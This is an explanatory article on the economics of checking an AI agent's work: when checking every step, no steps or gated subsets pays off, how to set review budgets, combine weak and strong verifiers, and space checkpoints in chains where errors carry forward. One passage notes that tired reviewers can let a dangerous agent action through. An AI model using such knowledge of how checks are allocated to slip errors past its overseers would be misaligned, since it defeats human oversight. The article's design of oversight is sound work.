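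Statisticians already knew this for special cases, such as items that are either good or bad and plans that accept or reject a batch based on one sample. The theorem covers a much wider class of inspection plans and allows the inspector to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent. Allowing for mistakes matters for agents because checks on their steps are rarely perfect. However, the theorem would not cover a verifier model that tends to keep missing the same kind of error.

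Vander Wiel and Vardeman also gave examples in which the best policy is neither all nor none. Some have a different cost structure, and in others the items are not independent, so inspecting one provides information about the rest. The all-or-none result also may not hold when the items don't look identical.

Checking only some of the steps can be best when the cost of several errors is more than the sum of their individual costs. Suppose the damage from uncaught errors grows with the square of their number, so that one costs 15, two cost 60 and three cost 135. This might happen if each error makes the others harder to trace. For the 50-step run with the example check, checking none and checking all each cost about 129, but checking 25 steps costs 114. The first checks prevent several errors from accumulating, which would do the most damage. The later checks mostly remove single errors, which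 do too little damage to justify the cost of checking.

Other departures from additivity make checking only some of the steps worse than checking all or none. Suppose instead that a run with any wrong steps left is worthless, with a flat loss of 250 however many remain. Checking none then costs about 231, checking all costs about 216, and checking half costs about 255, because the operator pays for 25 checks and still loses 78% of the runs. A task that an agent either passes or fails as a whole can have this kind of flat loss.

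**Using early checks to decide on later ones.** If the true error rate stays the same for ten runs, or 500 steps, the operator who thinks that p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% faces an average cost of 2,500 from checking none and 1,675 from checking all. Checking the first 50 steps and continuing only if at least one is found to be wrong lowers the average cost to about 1,508, provided that redoing a flagged step reveals whether it was wrong. The cost falls because the early checks help the operator distinguish a good agent from a bad one, which was not possible when the operator already knew p.

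**Steps that visibly differ.** Suppose half of the steps in a run have a 1% error rate and the other half 9%, and the operator can tell which are which. The average is still 5%. Accepting each safer step costs 1.00 and checking each riskier one costs 4.43, for an average of about 2.72 per step. Checking a random half takes the same number of checks but costs 4.175 per step, and checking everything costs 3.35. Within each group the steps are alike, so checking all or none is still best. The gain comes entirely from telling the groups apart before checking, which is done with a *gate*, a low-cost rule or score used to decide which steps to check.

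## Steps that differ: choosing which to check

A gate that is free and never wrong is the easiest case. Real gates cost something and miss some errors, so using one isn't always better than checking every step. The calculation starts with an operator who knows each step's error rate and error cost.

### A threshold for each step

If errors are independent and costs add across steps, the operator can decide on each step separately, using the single-step rule with that step's p and L. Checking a step instead of accepting it gains pt(L − R) − K − (1 − p)fR. The table applies this formula to four steps a coding agent might take, using the example check (K = 1, t = 0.8, f = 0.1, R = 10).

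| Step | Error rate | Error cost | Break-even error rate | Net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a settings file | 1% | 20 | 22.2% | −1.91 |
| Reword a comment in the code | 20% | 20 | 22.2% | −0.20 |
| Edit a function | 5% | 100 | 2.7% | 1.65 |
| Change a live database | 1% | 1,000 | 0.25% | 5.93 |

The comment is the step most likely to be wrong, but it isn't worth checking, because a mistake in it is only twice as bad as having to redo it. The database change, which goes wrong one time in a hundred, is the best of the four steps to check. No single cut-off on the error rate can pick out the right steps, because one low enough to include the database change also includes the other three.

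*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for people who review fields that software has read from financial documents. A field is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong exceeds the share of reviewed fields that stay wrong plus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If a review costs 1 and leaves 1% of reviewed fields wrong, this threshold is 1.1% for a field with an error cost of 1,000 and 6% for one with an error cost of 20. For a field with an error cost of 1, the threshold is 101%, so review is never worthwhile.

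### An imperfect gate

Operators rarely know the error rate of each step, so they use a proxy to choose which steps to check. They might use a rule, such as checking every command that deletes something, or a score, such as the agent's stated confidence. They can also use the phase of the work, which Zou and colleagues found to be a better basis for checking than a fixed interval.

Three numbers describe a gate. The *flag rate* q is the share of all steps that it sends to be checked, the *capture rate* s is the share of all wrong steps among them, and g is its cost per step. A share sp of all steps is then both wrong and flagged, and a share q − sp is right but flagged anyway. The gain over no checking, per step of the run, has four parts:

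| Part | Formula | Example (q = 0.2, s = 0.7, g = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | spt(L − R) | 2.520 |
| Checks | −qK | −0.200 |
| Needless rework | −(q − sp)fR | −0.165 |
| Running the gate | −g | 0 |
| Net gain V | | 2.155 |

Uniform checking is the special case q = s = 1 and g = 0, which gains 1.65. The gate selects 10 of the 50 steps for checking, and these contain 1.75 of the 2.5 errors. Compared with uniform checking, the gate loses 1.08 per step by missing errors but saves 1.585 on checks and needless rework.

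The formula assumes that the check catches the same share of wrong steps among flagged steps as it would among the others. This may not be true if the gate and the check miss the same kinds of errors.

Collecting the terms in s and q gives:

V = sp(t(L − R) + fR) − q(K + fR) − g

For a free gate, dividing by t(L − R) + fR turns the comparison with each uniform policy into a condition on the break-even error rate, (K + fR) / (t(L − R) + fR):

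- The gate beats checking none if sp/q is above the break-even rate.
- The gate beats checking all if (1 − s)p/(1 − q) is below the break-even rate.

The first ratio is the error rate among flagged steps and the second is the error rate among the rest. The gate splits the run into these two groups, and the operator applies the single-step rule to each. In the example, the error rate is 17.5% for flagged steps and 1.9% for the others. The break-even rate is 2.7%, so only the flagged steps are worth checking. If both rates were above 2.7%, the operator should check everything, however well the gate ranked the steps.

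Solving for s, with the gate's cost included, gives two *break-even capture rates*:

- to match checking none: s = (q(K + fR) + g) / (p(t(L − R) + fR))
- to match checking all: s = 1 − ((1 − q)(K + fR) − g) / (p(t(L − R) + fR))

In the example these are about 0.11 and 0.56. A gate that flagged 20% of steps at random would capture 20% of errors, enough to beat no checking but far too few to beat full checking.

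The next table shows how the best policy changes with the error rate and the error cost. The gate is free, flags 20% of steps and captures 70% of errors in every row.

| Case | Gain from checking all | Gain from the gate | s needed to match none | s needed to match all | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5%, L = 100 | −1.64 | −0.14 | Above 1 | Any | None |
| p = 1%, L = 100 | −1.27 | 0.11 | 0.55 | Any | Gate |
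| p = 5%, L = 100 | 1.65 | 2.16 | 0.11 | 0.56 | Gate |
| p = 5%, L = 1,000 | 37.65 | 27.36 | 0.01 | 0.96 | All |

With L = 100, this gate is the best policy at error rates between about 0.8% and 7.3%. Below that range, even the flagged steps are too reliable to be worth checking, and above it, the unflagged steps are too unreliable to skip. Raising L to 1,000 lowers the break-even error rate to 0.25%. The unflagged steps have an error rate of 1.9%, so they are then worth checking too. A gate with the same flag rate would have to catch 96% of errors to do as well as checking every step.

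In the last row, however, redoing every step without a check gains 40, slightly more than checking them all. If the operator redoes only the steps that the gate flags, without checking them, and checks the rest, the gain is 43.3. A gate that is too weak to justify skipping checks on the safer steps can therefore still identify steps so risky that it is better to redo them without a check.

The operator incurs the gate's cost, g, on every step, so even a small cost adds up. At p = 5% and L = 100, checking every step is better than using the gate once g exceeds 0.505, about half the cost of a check. If g exceeds (s − q)(K + fR), which is 1.00 in the example, then at any error rate either checking every step or checking none is better than using the gate.

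### Where to set the cut-off

Many gates produce a score, so the operator also chooses how many steps to flag. Suppose flagging the riskiest 10% of steps catches half the errors, and each further 10% catches fewer errors than the last.

| Steps flagged (q) | Errors captured (s) | Error rate of the newly added steps at p = 5% | V at p = 5% | V at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 1.63 | 0.17 |
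| 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.16 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 85% | 3.75% | 2.30 | −0.18 |
| 60% | 93% | 2% | 2.19 | −0.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 1.65 | −1.27 |

The operator should keep lowering the cut-off as long as the steps it adds have an error rate above 2.7%. Of the flag rates in the table, 40% is best for an agent that errs on 5% of steps and 10% for an agent that errs on 1%. The operator should not set the cut-off by the average error rate among all flagged steps. For the agent that errs on 5% of steps, that average is still 7.75% when 60% of steps are flagged, well above the break-even rate of 2.7%, although checking the last steps added loses money.

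Doctors make the same three-way comparison with a method called decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates it with men who have a raised level of a marker for prostate cancer. A doctor can send all of them for a biopsy, none of them, or only those whom a second test picks out. The second test corresponds to the gate and the biopsy to the check. Each policy's "net benefit" is the share of patients who have the cancer and get a biopsy, minus the share who get a needless biopsy times the odds at the doctor's threshold. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9.

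If the break-even error rate replaces the doctor's threshold, V is the same quantity in different units. For a free gate, V equals the net benefit times [t(L − R) − K], a factor of 71 in the example. Vickers and Elkin, who introduced the method in 2006, also subtracted a "test harm" for the burden of the second test. This harm corresponds to the gate's cost.

In the hypothetical data that Vickers and colleagues use, 10% of the men have dangerous cancer, and a simple second test detects 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Biopsying everyone is better than using the test if the doctor's threshold is below about 7%, and biopsying no one is better if it is above about 31%. So using a fairly poor test can be the best policy for one doctor but a bad policy for another who worries more about missing a cancer.

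They also warn that a model can rank patients correctly and still misstate their risks. If it divided every risk estimate by ten, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4% and might refuse a biopsy. A gate with similarly low scores would send too few steps to be checked. The operator can correct this by measuring the error rate at each score, but that requires checking some of the steps the gate would let through.

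### A fixed review budget

A human checker may not have time to review every step worth checking. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs times the time needed to review one properly can't exceed the reviewers' available time. If a step takes six minutes to review, a 50-step run takes five hours. A reviewer with one hour can review ten steps properly or rush through all 50. Evidence from patent offices, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, suggests that rushing makes reviews worse. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

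If every check takes equally long, the operator should rank steps by their net gain from checking and work down the list until the time runs out or the gain falls to zero. If the times differ, the ranking should use net gain per minute. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes for these four steps:

| Step | Net gain | Minutes | Gain per minute | Net gain after charging 0.45 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
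| Move the database to a new format | 12.0 | 30 | 0.40 | −1.50 |
| Edit the payment code | 9.0 | 10 | 0.90 | 4.50 |
| Change who has access | 6.0 | 5 | 1.20 | 3.75 |
| Add a search function | 7.5 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If the checks were ranked by total gain, the database check would come first and take up the whole half hour, for a gain of 12. The other three checks together also take 30 minutes, but gain 22.5.

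The operator can also use the last column to reach the same choice, by adding a charge for scarce time to K and checking every step that is still worth checking. Any charge between 0.40 and 0.50 a minute selects the same three steps. Everett (1963) proved in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* that if a selection is the best one at some charge for a resource, no other selection that uses the same amount or less of that resource can do better. His proof covers yes-or-no choices as well as continuous ones, so it applies to checks.

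The single-step thresholds still hold if we treat scarcity as part of K. In the cut-off table above, the operator at p = 5% would like to check 40% of steps, or 20 per run. If the reviewer can manage only 10, the next steps in line have an error rate of 3.75%, and checking one of them would gain 0.74. Raising K from 1 to just over 1.74 excludes these steps, because it moves the break-even error rate from 2.7% to just over 3.75%. Making room for one more check is therefore worthwhile only if it adds no more than 0.74 to K.

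For some budgets, no minimum gain per minute selects the best set of checks, because the operator can't do half a check. Suppose the operator has 30 minutes, and one check gains 8 in 10 minutes while another gains 21 in 30 minutes. An operator who ranks checks by gain per minute picks the first and no longer has time for the second. Finding the best set is known as the knapsack problem. Ranking by gain per minute and stopping at the first check that doesn't fit loses at most that check's gain, so this shortcut is good enough when there are many small checks.

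*Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies the same idea to dividing attention among parts of the work. It compares this to allocating power among radio channels, where power should go to the channels whose signal it improves most. For example, a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

All of these calculations treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that accuracy depends on how many actions the gate sends for review. It compares a gate that sends a person five actions a day for approval with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second person is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a dangerous action can get through. The paper supports this with modeling on scored data but does not test human reviewers.

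If reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they check more steps, the case for checking everything is weaker than the earlier table suggests. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors when checking a fifth of the steps but only 50% when checking them all. At L = 1,000, full checking then gains 22.8 instead of 37.65, less than the gate's 27.36. The gate gains more whenever the true-positive rate under full checking is below about 0.59.

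### Why uncertainty alone is a poor ranking

The easiest gate to build ranks steps by how unsure the agent or a model is about them, and it is often much better than no gate. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) tested this on medical images that either an algorithm or doctors could grade. It chose images for the doctors using the algorithm's own uncertainty, which took no extra work to obtain and is highest when the algorithm puts the probability of disease at 50%. This split beat leaving every image to the algorithm or every image to the doctors. Models trained specifically to predict errors did better still.

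But a ranking by uncertainty leaves out the error cost. In the four-step table at the start, it would put the comment first and the database change tied for last. Tax audits show how much this can matter. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used data from about 72,000 randomly selected audits to simulate how the US tax agency, the IRS, might choose whom to audit. They held the audit rate at 0.644% of taxpayers, the average at the time.

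| What the model ranks by | Audits that found no significant error | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a misreport | 3.5% | $3.05 billion |
| Expected size of the misreport | 23.3% | $10.22 billion |

Both rows use the same type of model. The model in the first row was very good at finding people who had misreported something, but the amounts were small. The model in the second row was wrong more than six times as often but raised over three times as much money. An operator who judges a gate by the share of its flags that are correct would choose the first.

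Audits also differ in cost, with those of the highest earners costing up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, which the IRS does by mail. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, ranking by expected amount raised $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from ranking by probability. Ranking by expected amount per dollar of audit cost raised $21.1 billion, but it directed nearly all audits at people on lower incomes, which the researchers regard as unfair. The ranking reflects such a harm only if someone includes it in the costs.

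A third factor is whether a reviewer can correct the error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of reviewing an answer by multiplying the probability that it is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost every review went to a wrong answer, whether they ranked answers by risk alone or by review value. But ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk alone.

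In the gate model, the two rankings had nearly the same s, but the errors they captured differed in value. This result depends on the benchmark's design, though. Park and colleagues created the errors themselves, and they give no credit for withholding an answer that nobody can correct. Their preferred ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because those were often hard to repair. An operator who can stop an agent before it does harm benefits from finding such errors even if they can't be repaired.

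When error costs vary, the operator should measure capture as a share of expected loss rather than of errors. A gate that flags only database changes might capture 5% of an agent's errors but most of the damage.

### Paying for a strong check only when a weak one is unsure

Besides choosing which steps to check, a gate can often have a step redone immediately if its score is bad enough. Kiyani and colleagues base their two-threshold policy on this possibility. In their model, a response is either a complete answer or a single step. A *weak verifier* gives each response a score w between 0 and 1, and a *strong verifier* determines whether the response is right.

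They measure a policy by three rates:

- the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without a strong check (type-I error)
- the share of right responses that it rejects without a strong check (type-II error)
- the share of all responses that go to the strong verifier.

The best policy minimizes the third rate plus a weighted sum of the first two. The penalty for accepting one wrong response, A, is the first weight divided by the share of responses that are wrong. The penalty for rejecting one right response, B, is the second weight divided by the share that are right. Both penalties are in units of one strong check.

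The proof assumes that the weak verifier is *calibrated*, which means that 80% of responses with a score of 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other score. At a score of w, the expected loss is A(1 − w) for accepting, Bw for rejecting and 1 for a strong check. To minimize expected loss, the system should reject when w is below 1/B, accept when w is above 1 − 1/A and use the strong check in between. If 1/B is larger than 1 − 1/A, the system should never use the strong check.

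In the running example with a perfect check, A = (L − R)/K = 90 and B = R/K = 10, which gives the same error-rate limits as before, 1.1% and 90%.

Calibration isn't enough to make a weak verifier useful. One that gave every step of the example agent a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would send every step to the strong verifier. The scores also have to be *sharp*, meaning often close to 0 or 1. With a better strong check, the gate has to capture more errors, because the check would have caught more of the ones it lets through. With the example check, a free gate that flags 20% of steps has to capture 56% of errors to match full checking. With a perfect check at the same price, it has to capture 82%.

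Quality engineers developed this kind of policy decades earlier. Tang (1988), in *Design of a two‐stage screening procedure using correlated variables*, considered products whose performance is expensive to measure. The factory first takes a cheaper measurement that is correlated with performance, then takes the expensive one only for items that the first leaves unclear. Bai, Kwon and Lee (1995), in *An economic two‐stage screening procedure with a prescribed outgoing quality*, also used a cheap measurement to sort items into accepted, rejected and undecided. They set the two cut-offs between these groups to minimize the costs of inspection and misclassification while keeping average quality at a required level.

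Real verifiers are rarely calibrated, and the work they check changes over time, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts the two thresholds during use. The user sets a target rate for each type of error, say 5%. Whenever the strong verifier finds a wrong response, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold if the weak score was above it, and lowers it by a much smaller amount if the score was below. These adjustments balance when 5% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The rejection threshold is adjusted in the same way, using right responses.

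The algorithm also sends a few responses to the strong verifier at random even when the weak score is decisive. Without these random checks, repeated wrong acceptances could go undetected. The checks get extra weight in the updates to make up for being rare.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within a margin of their targets that shrinks over time, whatever the responses and however poor the weak verifier. With adjustment steps of 0.05 and a one-in-ten chance of a random strong check, the guarantee at 95% confidence still allows the type-I error rate to exceed its target by 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses. In their experiments, the error rates ended much closer to their 5% targets, between 4.3% and 5.4%.

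One experiment used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each move, and the strong verifier was a program that compared the move with the solution. The last column below shows the number of additional strong checks per additional puzzle solved, relative to the row above.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle | Extra checks per extra puzzle solved |
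|---|---|---|---|
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 | |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 | 29 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 17 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 26 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 81 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | 223 |

With a target of 1%, the system solved nearly as many puzzles as with full checking and used 46% fewer strong checks. Moving from this target to full checking makes sense only if a solved puzzle is worth more than about 223 strong checks, although differences of one percentage point may be partly noise. Using the same number of strong checks as the 1% target on a random selection of puzzles, and none on the others, would solve about 39.3%.

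The savings were smaller on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the system solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem and 63.5% with 2.8. The weak scores were much less decisive there than on easy problems. The strong verifier was GPT-4o with access to the correct answer, which an operator wouldn't normally have.

The policy uses only the weak score, so it treats a wrong comment and a wrong database change alike if they score the same. Its error rates are averages over all the cases it handles, and they could be well above target for one type of work. Kiyani and colleagues name this as the main limitation and suggest thresholds that depend on context. An operator could move in that direction by grouping steps by how serious an error would be and setting separate thresholds for each group.

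The choice of weak verifier matters a lot. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) ran the same algorithm with two very small models as weak verifiers and a target of 20% for both errors. The system accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong responses across four sets of problems. On MATH, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83. Their own method, which learns which of the two verifiers to use for each response, met the target on all four sets. It also considers how many of the generator's other answers agree with the one being checked, which may explain part of the improvement.

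Their figures also show when a more expensive gate is worthwhile. A strong check cost 1 per response, the larger of the two verifiers 0.20, and the smaller 0.10. On MATH, the larger verifier reduced the share of responses needing a strong check from 27% to 14%, and the total cost per response fell from 0.37 to 0.34. On a set of trivia questions, it reduced the share only from 19% to 14%, and the total cost rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

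## Errors that carry forward: how often to check

The calculations so far assume that an uncaught error affects only its own step, but in many tasks errors spread. If an agent misreads a figure at step 3 of a 50-step task and every later step builds on it, those later steps are worthless even if the agent makes no other mistake. The simplest model of this is a chain, in which each step uses the result of the one before and a single uncaught error spoils everything after it.

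In a chain, one check can also cover many steps, since the result after step 8 is right only if all eight steps were right. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the last *checkpoint*, a saved state that has passed a check, and redoes the work from there. The operator therefore has to decide how far apart to space the checks, and the best choice is often somewhere between checking every step and checking only at the end.

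### The checkpoint law

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues derive the cost of checking at regular intervals. An agent must complete n steps, each of which independently goes wrong with probability p. After every k steps, the operator runs a check that is never wrong. The check costs K, which is equivalent to c steps, where c is K divided by the cost of running one step. If the check finds an error, the agent redoes all k steps; otherwise, it saves a checkpoint and moves on.

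- One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c.
- The attempt passes if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − p)^k.
- A segment therefore takes (1 − p)^(−k) attempts on average.
- The run has n/k segments.

Multiplying these together gives the expected cost of the run:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − p)^(−k)

The table applies this to a chain of 16 steps. It uses p = 0.049, the error rate Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra, and assumes that a check costs as much as one step (c = 1).

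| Steps between checks (k) | Chance that a segment passes | Attempts per segment | Expected cost T(k), in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 1.05 | 33.65 |
| 2 | 90.4% | 1.11 | 26.54 |
| 4 | 81.8% | 1.22 | 24.45 |
| 8 | 66.9% | 1.49 | 26.90 |
| 16 | 44.8% | 2.23 | 37.98 |

Checking every four steps costs about 27% less than checking every step and 36% less than checking only at the end. When every step is checked, the 16 checks cost as much as the work itself. With only a final check, the agent has to run the whole chain more than twice on average.

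For independent steps with additive costs, the saving from a check did not depend on how many other steps the operator checked, so checking only a fraction of them was never the best choice. In a chain, where errors carry forward, a check saves more when the previous one is further back, because more work is at risk. The spacing of checks therefore matters. Four checks after steps 1, 2, 3 and 16 would cost 33.2, compared with 24.45 for four evenly spaced ones.

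To find the best interval, divide T(k) by n and take logarithms, which gives ln(1 + c/k) + bk, where b = −ln(1 − p). The slope is zero when b = c/(k(k + c)), or k² + ck = c/b. The positive solution is:

k* = (√(c² + 4c/b) − c) / 2

In the example, b is 0.0502 and k* is 3.99. T(k) falls until k* and rises after it, so the best whole-number k is one of the two on either side of k*.

If c and p are both small enough, k* is close to √(c/p). Checks add c/k per step. Rework adds about pk per step, because a segment fails with probability of about pk and then takes k steps to redo. The sum is lowest when these two terms are equal, at about 2√(cp) per step. If c falls to a quarter of its value, the operator should therefore check twice as often, and the overhead halves.

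| Price of a check (c) | Exact optimum k* | √(c/p) | Best interval that divides 16 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 18.51 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4 | 24.45 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8 | 35.87 |
| 16 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 16 | 71.49 |

The square-root approximation is good when checks use few resources and poor when they use many. The exact formula is hardly more work, so there is little reason to use the square root except for a quick estimate.

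### When to check every step

Checking every step costs no more than checking every second step when T(1) ≤ T(2):

- (1 + c)/(1 − p) ≤ (2 + c)/(2(1 − p)²)
- 2(1 + c)(1 − p) ≤ 2 + c (multiplying both sides by 2(1 − p)²)
- p ≥ c / (2(1 + c))

Since T(k) has only one low point, longer intervals can't do better in that case either. If a check uses as many resources as a step, the error rate has to be at least 25% to justify checking every step. If it uses a tenth as many, 4.5% is enough. Above 50%, checking every step is best no matter how many resources a check uses.

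In the running example, checking every step is best by a small margin. Suppose running a step costs the same as redoing one, R = 10, and a perfect check costs K = 1, so c = 0.1. With 50 steps and p = 5%, checking every step costs the equivalent of 57.9 steps, and checking every second step costs 58.2. Checking only at the end costs 651, because just 8% of attempts at the full run succeed.

The law assumes that the operator never accepts a wrong result. An operator who can accept one can also choose not to check at all. In the 16-step chain with c = 1, not checking takes 16 steps' work and gives a wrong result 55% of the time. Checking every four steps takes 8.45 steps' more work, which is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong result is worth more than about 15 steps' work.

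The price of a check must also have a fixed part, or there is no reason to wait. A test suite may take ten minutes whether the agent has made one edit or five, so running it less often saves money. But a verifier model that reads every step costs more to run after five steps than after one. Zhao and colleagues show that if the price is purely proportional to the number of steps, the best interval is always one step. If the price has both a fixed and a per-step part, the law still holds, with c equal to the fixed part divided by (1 + the price per step). A check that costs 1 plus 0.5 per step has an effective c of 0.67, which lowers k* in the example from 4.0 to 3.3.

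### Testing the law on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested these predictions on their arithmetic chains. Each of the 16 steps multiplies the current number by one known constant, adds another and keeps the last 16 digits. The researchers estimated error rates and prices on one set of chains and finalized their forecasts before measuring the results on different chains.

The first test used a perfect check with assigned prices of 1, 4 and 16 steps. The forecasts for how often the agent would have to attempt a segment were close:

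| Steps between checks | Forecast attempts per segment | Measured attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

For k = 4 and a price of 1, the forecast cost was 24.4 and the measured cost was 24.2, with a 95% interval from 22.3 to 26.3. Among the checking intervals tested, 4, 8 and 16 steps had the lowest measured cost at the three prices, as forecast. But at a price of 16, the formula's predicted costs for checking every 8 and every 16 steps are within 0.4% of each other, so the measured order of those two could easily have been reversed.

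The second test ran each policy on 100 new chains. The policies included running without checks, sampling several answers per step, checking each step, and checking segments. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%, and each check counted as 0.874 steps, the figure measured for the model's own yes-or-no check. A rule fixed in advance selected the policy of checking every four steps, which failed on one of its 100 chains. Counting checks, it used the fewest steps of any policy that they could certify as meeting the target. It used 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast. The bare formula with p = 0.049 gives 23.8, so the forecast and the result were both about 6% above it.

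The segment check was a program that computed the right answer directly. It could do this because two multiply-and-add steps in a row are equivalent to a single one with different constants, so the program could combine the constants for a whole segment. An operator with such a program wouldn't need the agent. The contest therefore supports using the law to choose the interval once a reliable check exists, but it isn't evidence that a language model could check this well. When Zhao and colleagues tested the model as a verifier, it treated natural errors differently from errors they had planted, and its mistakes varied accordingly.

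A model with a single error rate did not describe repeated samples well because the rate varied along the chains. The law still gives a range for the expected cost if the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, including after a return to a checkpoint. The expected cost then lies between the values of T(k) at those limits. With limits of 2% and 10%, the expected cost of checking every four steps in the example is between 21.7 and 30.5. The best interval is about 7 steps at 2% and between 2 and 3 steps at 10%, so equally spaced checks are no longer clearly the best choice.

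Some long tasks can be done in a single call instead of a chain of separate steps. In another experiment, the same model worked through chains of 16 competition math problems in which each problem used the previous answer. With one problem per call and a check on each answer, it solved all 70 chains, using 3,217 input tokens per chain. With the whole chain in a single call, it solved 65, using 1,311. An operator might reasonably prefer the single call if a wrong result would do little harm. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the checks, since the two versions also divided the work differently.

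### Crashes and silent errors

Computer engineers worked out the square-root rule half a century earlier, for machines that crash. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young asked how often a long job should save its state so that a failure doesn't force it to start again. He noted that operators were using various rules of thumb with little justification. He calculated the best interval between saves as √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). On an IBM mainframe he knew, saving took 15 seconds and failures came about every 14.7 hours, which gives an interval of 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that the rule has been in use ever since.

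Young treated failures as random but said that in practice they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." An agent's failures can cluster for the same reason when it retries a failed step without understanding the cause.

Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined Young's rule at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the time between failures could be short compared with the time needed to save. With five minutes per save and a failure every 24 hours, Daly's formula gives an interval of 117 minutes, and Young's gives 120. With a failure every 15 minutes, they give 9.1 and 12.2 minutes. Daly also showed that the time needed to restart after a failure doesn't affect the best interval, because it lengthens the run by the same proportion for every interval.

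Unlike a crash, many of an agent's errors aren't obvious when they happen. They resemble what computer engineers call *silent errors*, such as a cosmic ray changing a few bits in memory while the program keeps running. Silent errors became a concern as supercomputers grew. Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2015) calculate in *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions* that a machine with a million nodes would have a failure about every 50 minutes even if each node failed only once a century.

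Saving alone doesn't protect against a silent error, because the saved state may already be corrupt. The simplest remedy is to check the state just before every save. The best interval is then √((time to save + time to check) × average time between errors). Young's formula has an extra factor of 2 under the square root because a crash stops the job at once, on average halfway through an interval, and so wastes only half an interval of work. A silent error stays hidden until the check at the end, so the machine has to redo the whole interval. If saving takes no time, the average time between errors is 1/p steps and a check takes as long as c steps, the best interval is √(c/p) steps, as in the checkpoint law.

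Saving an agent's state, for example by copying the files it has changed, usually takes far less time than checking it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyzed a policy of saving often, checking rarely, and looking back for the last good state when a check fails. It found that the policy gained little, even when a check took about 17 times as long as a save, because looking back requires more checks, which use up much of the time gained from the extra saves.

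The 16-step chain gives a similar result. Suppose saves are free and the agent makes one after every step. If a check after eight steps fails, three more checks, each at the middle of the remaining range, find the first wrong step, and the agent redoes the work only from there. This lowers the cost of checking every eight steps from 26.9 to about 24.9, still slightly more than checking every four steps and redoing whole segments.

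### Cheap checks that catch only some errors

A check that catches every error is often slow, and faster ones may catch half. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2015), in *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?*, worked out when to add these partial checks between full ones. In their model, the machine runs a full check before every save, so it never saves a corrupt state as a checkpoint. Partial checks catch some errors earlier, and the machine then returns to the last checkpoint without finishing the work left before the next save.

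They rank partial checks by an *accuracy-to-cost ratio*:

- The accuracy is t/(2 − t), where t is the true-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect check but only 1/3 for one that catches half of all errors.
- The relative cost is the cost of the partial check divided by the combined cost of a full check and a save.
- The ratio is the accuracy divided by the relative cost.

A partial check is worth adding only if its ratio is above 2. So if saves are free, a check that catches 80% of errors must cost less than a third as much as a full one, and a check that catches 50% must cost less than a sixth as much.

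The main example is a future supercomputer that has an error about every 8.8 hours and takes ten minutes each for a full check and a save. Without partial checks, errors and precautions add 39% to the running time. The table compares three detectors, each with its best number of partial checks.

| Errors caught | Time per check | Accuracy | Accuracy-to-cost ratio | Partial checks per full check | Added running time |
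|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 seconds | 0.33 | 133 | 32 | 30% |
| 80% | 6 seconds | 0.67 | 133 | 16 | 30% |
| 95% | 30 seconds | 0.90 | 36 | 5 | 32% |

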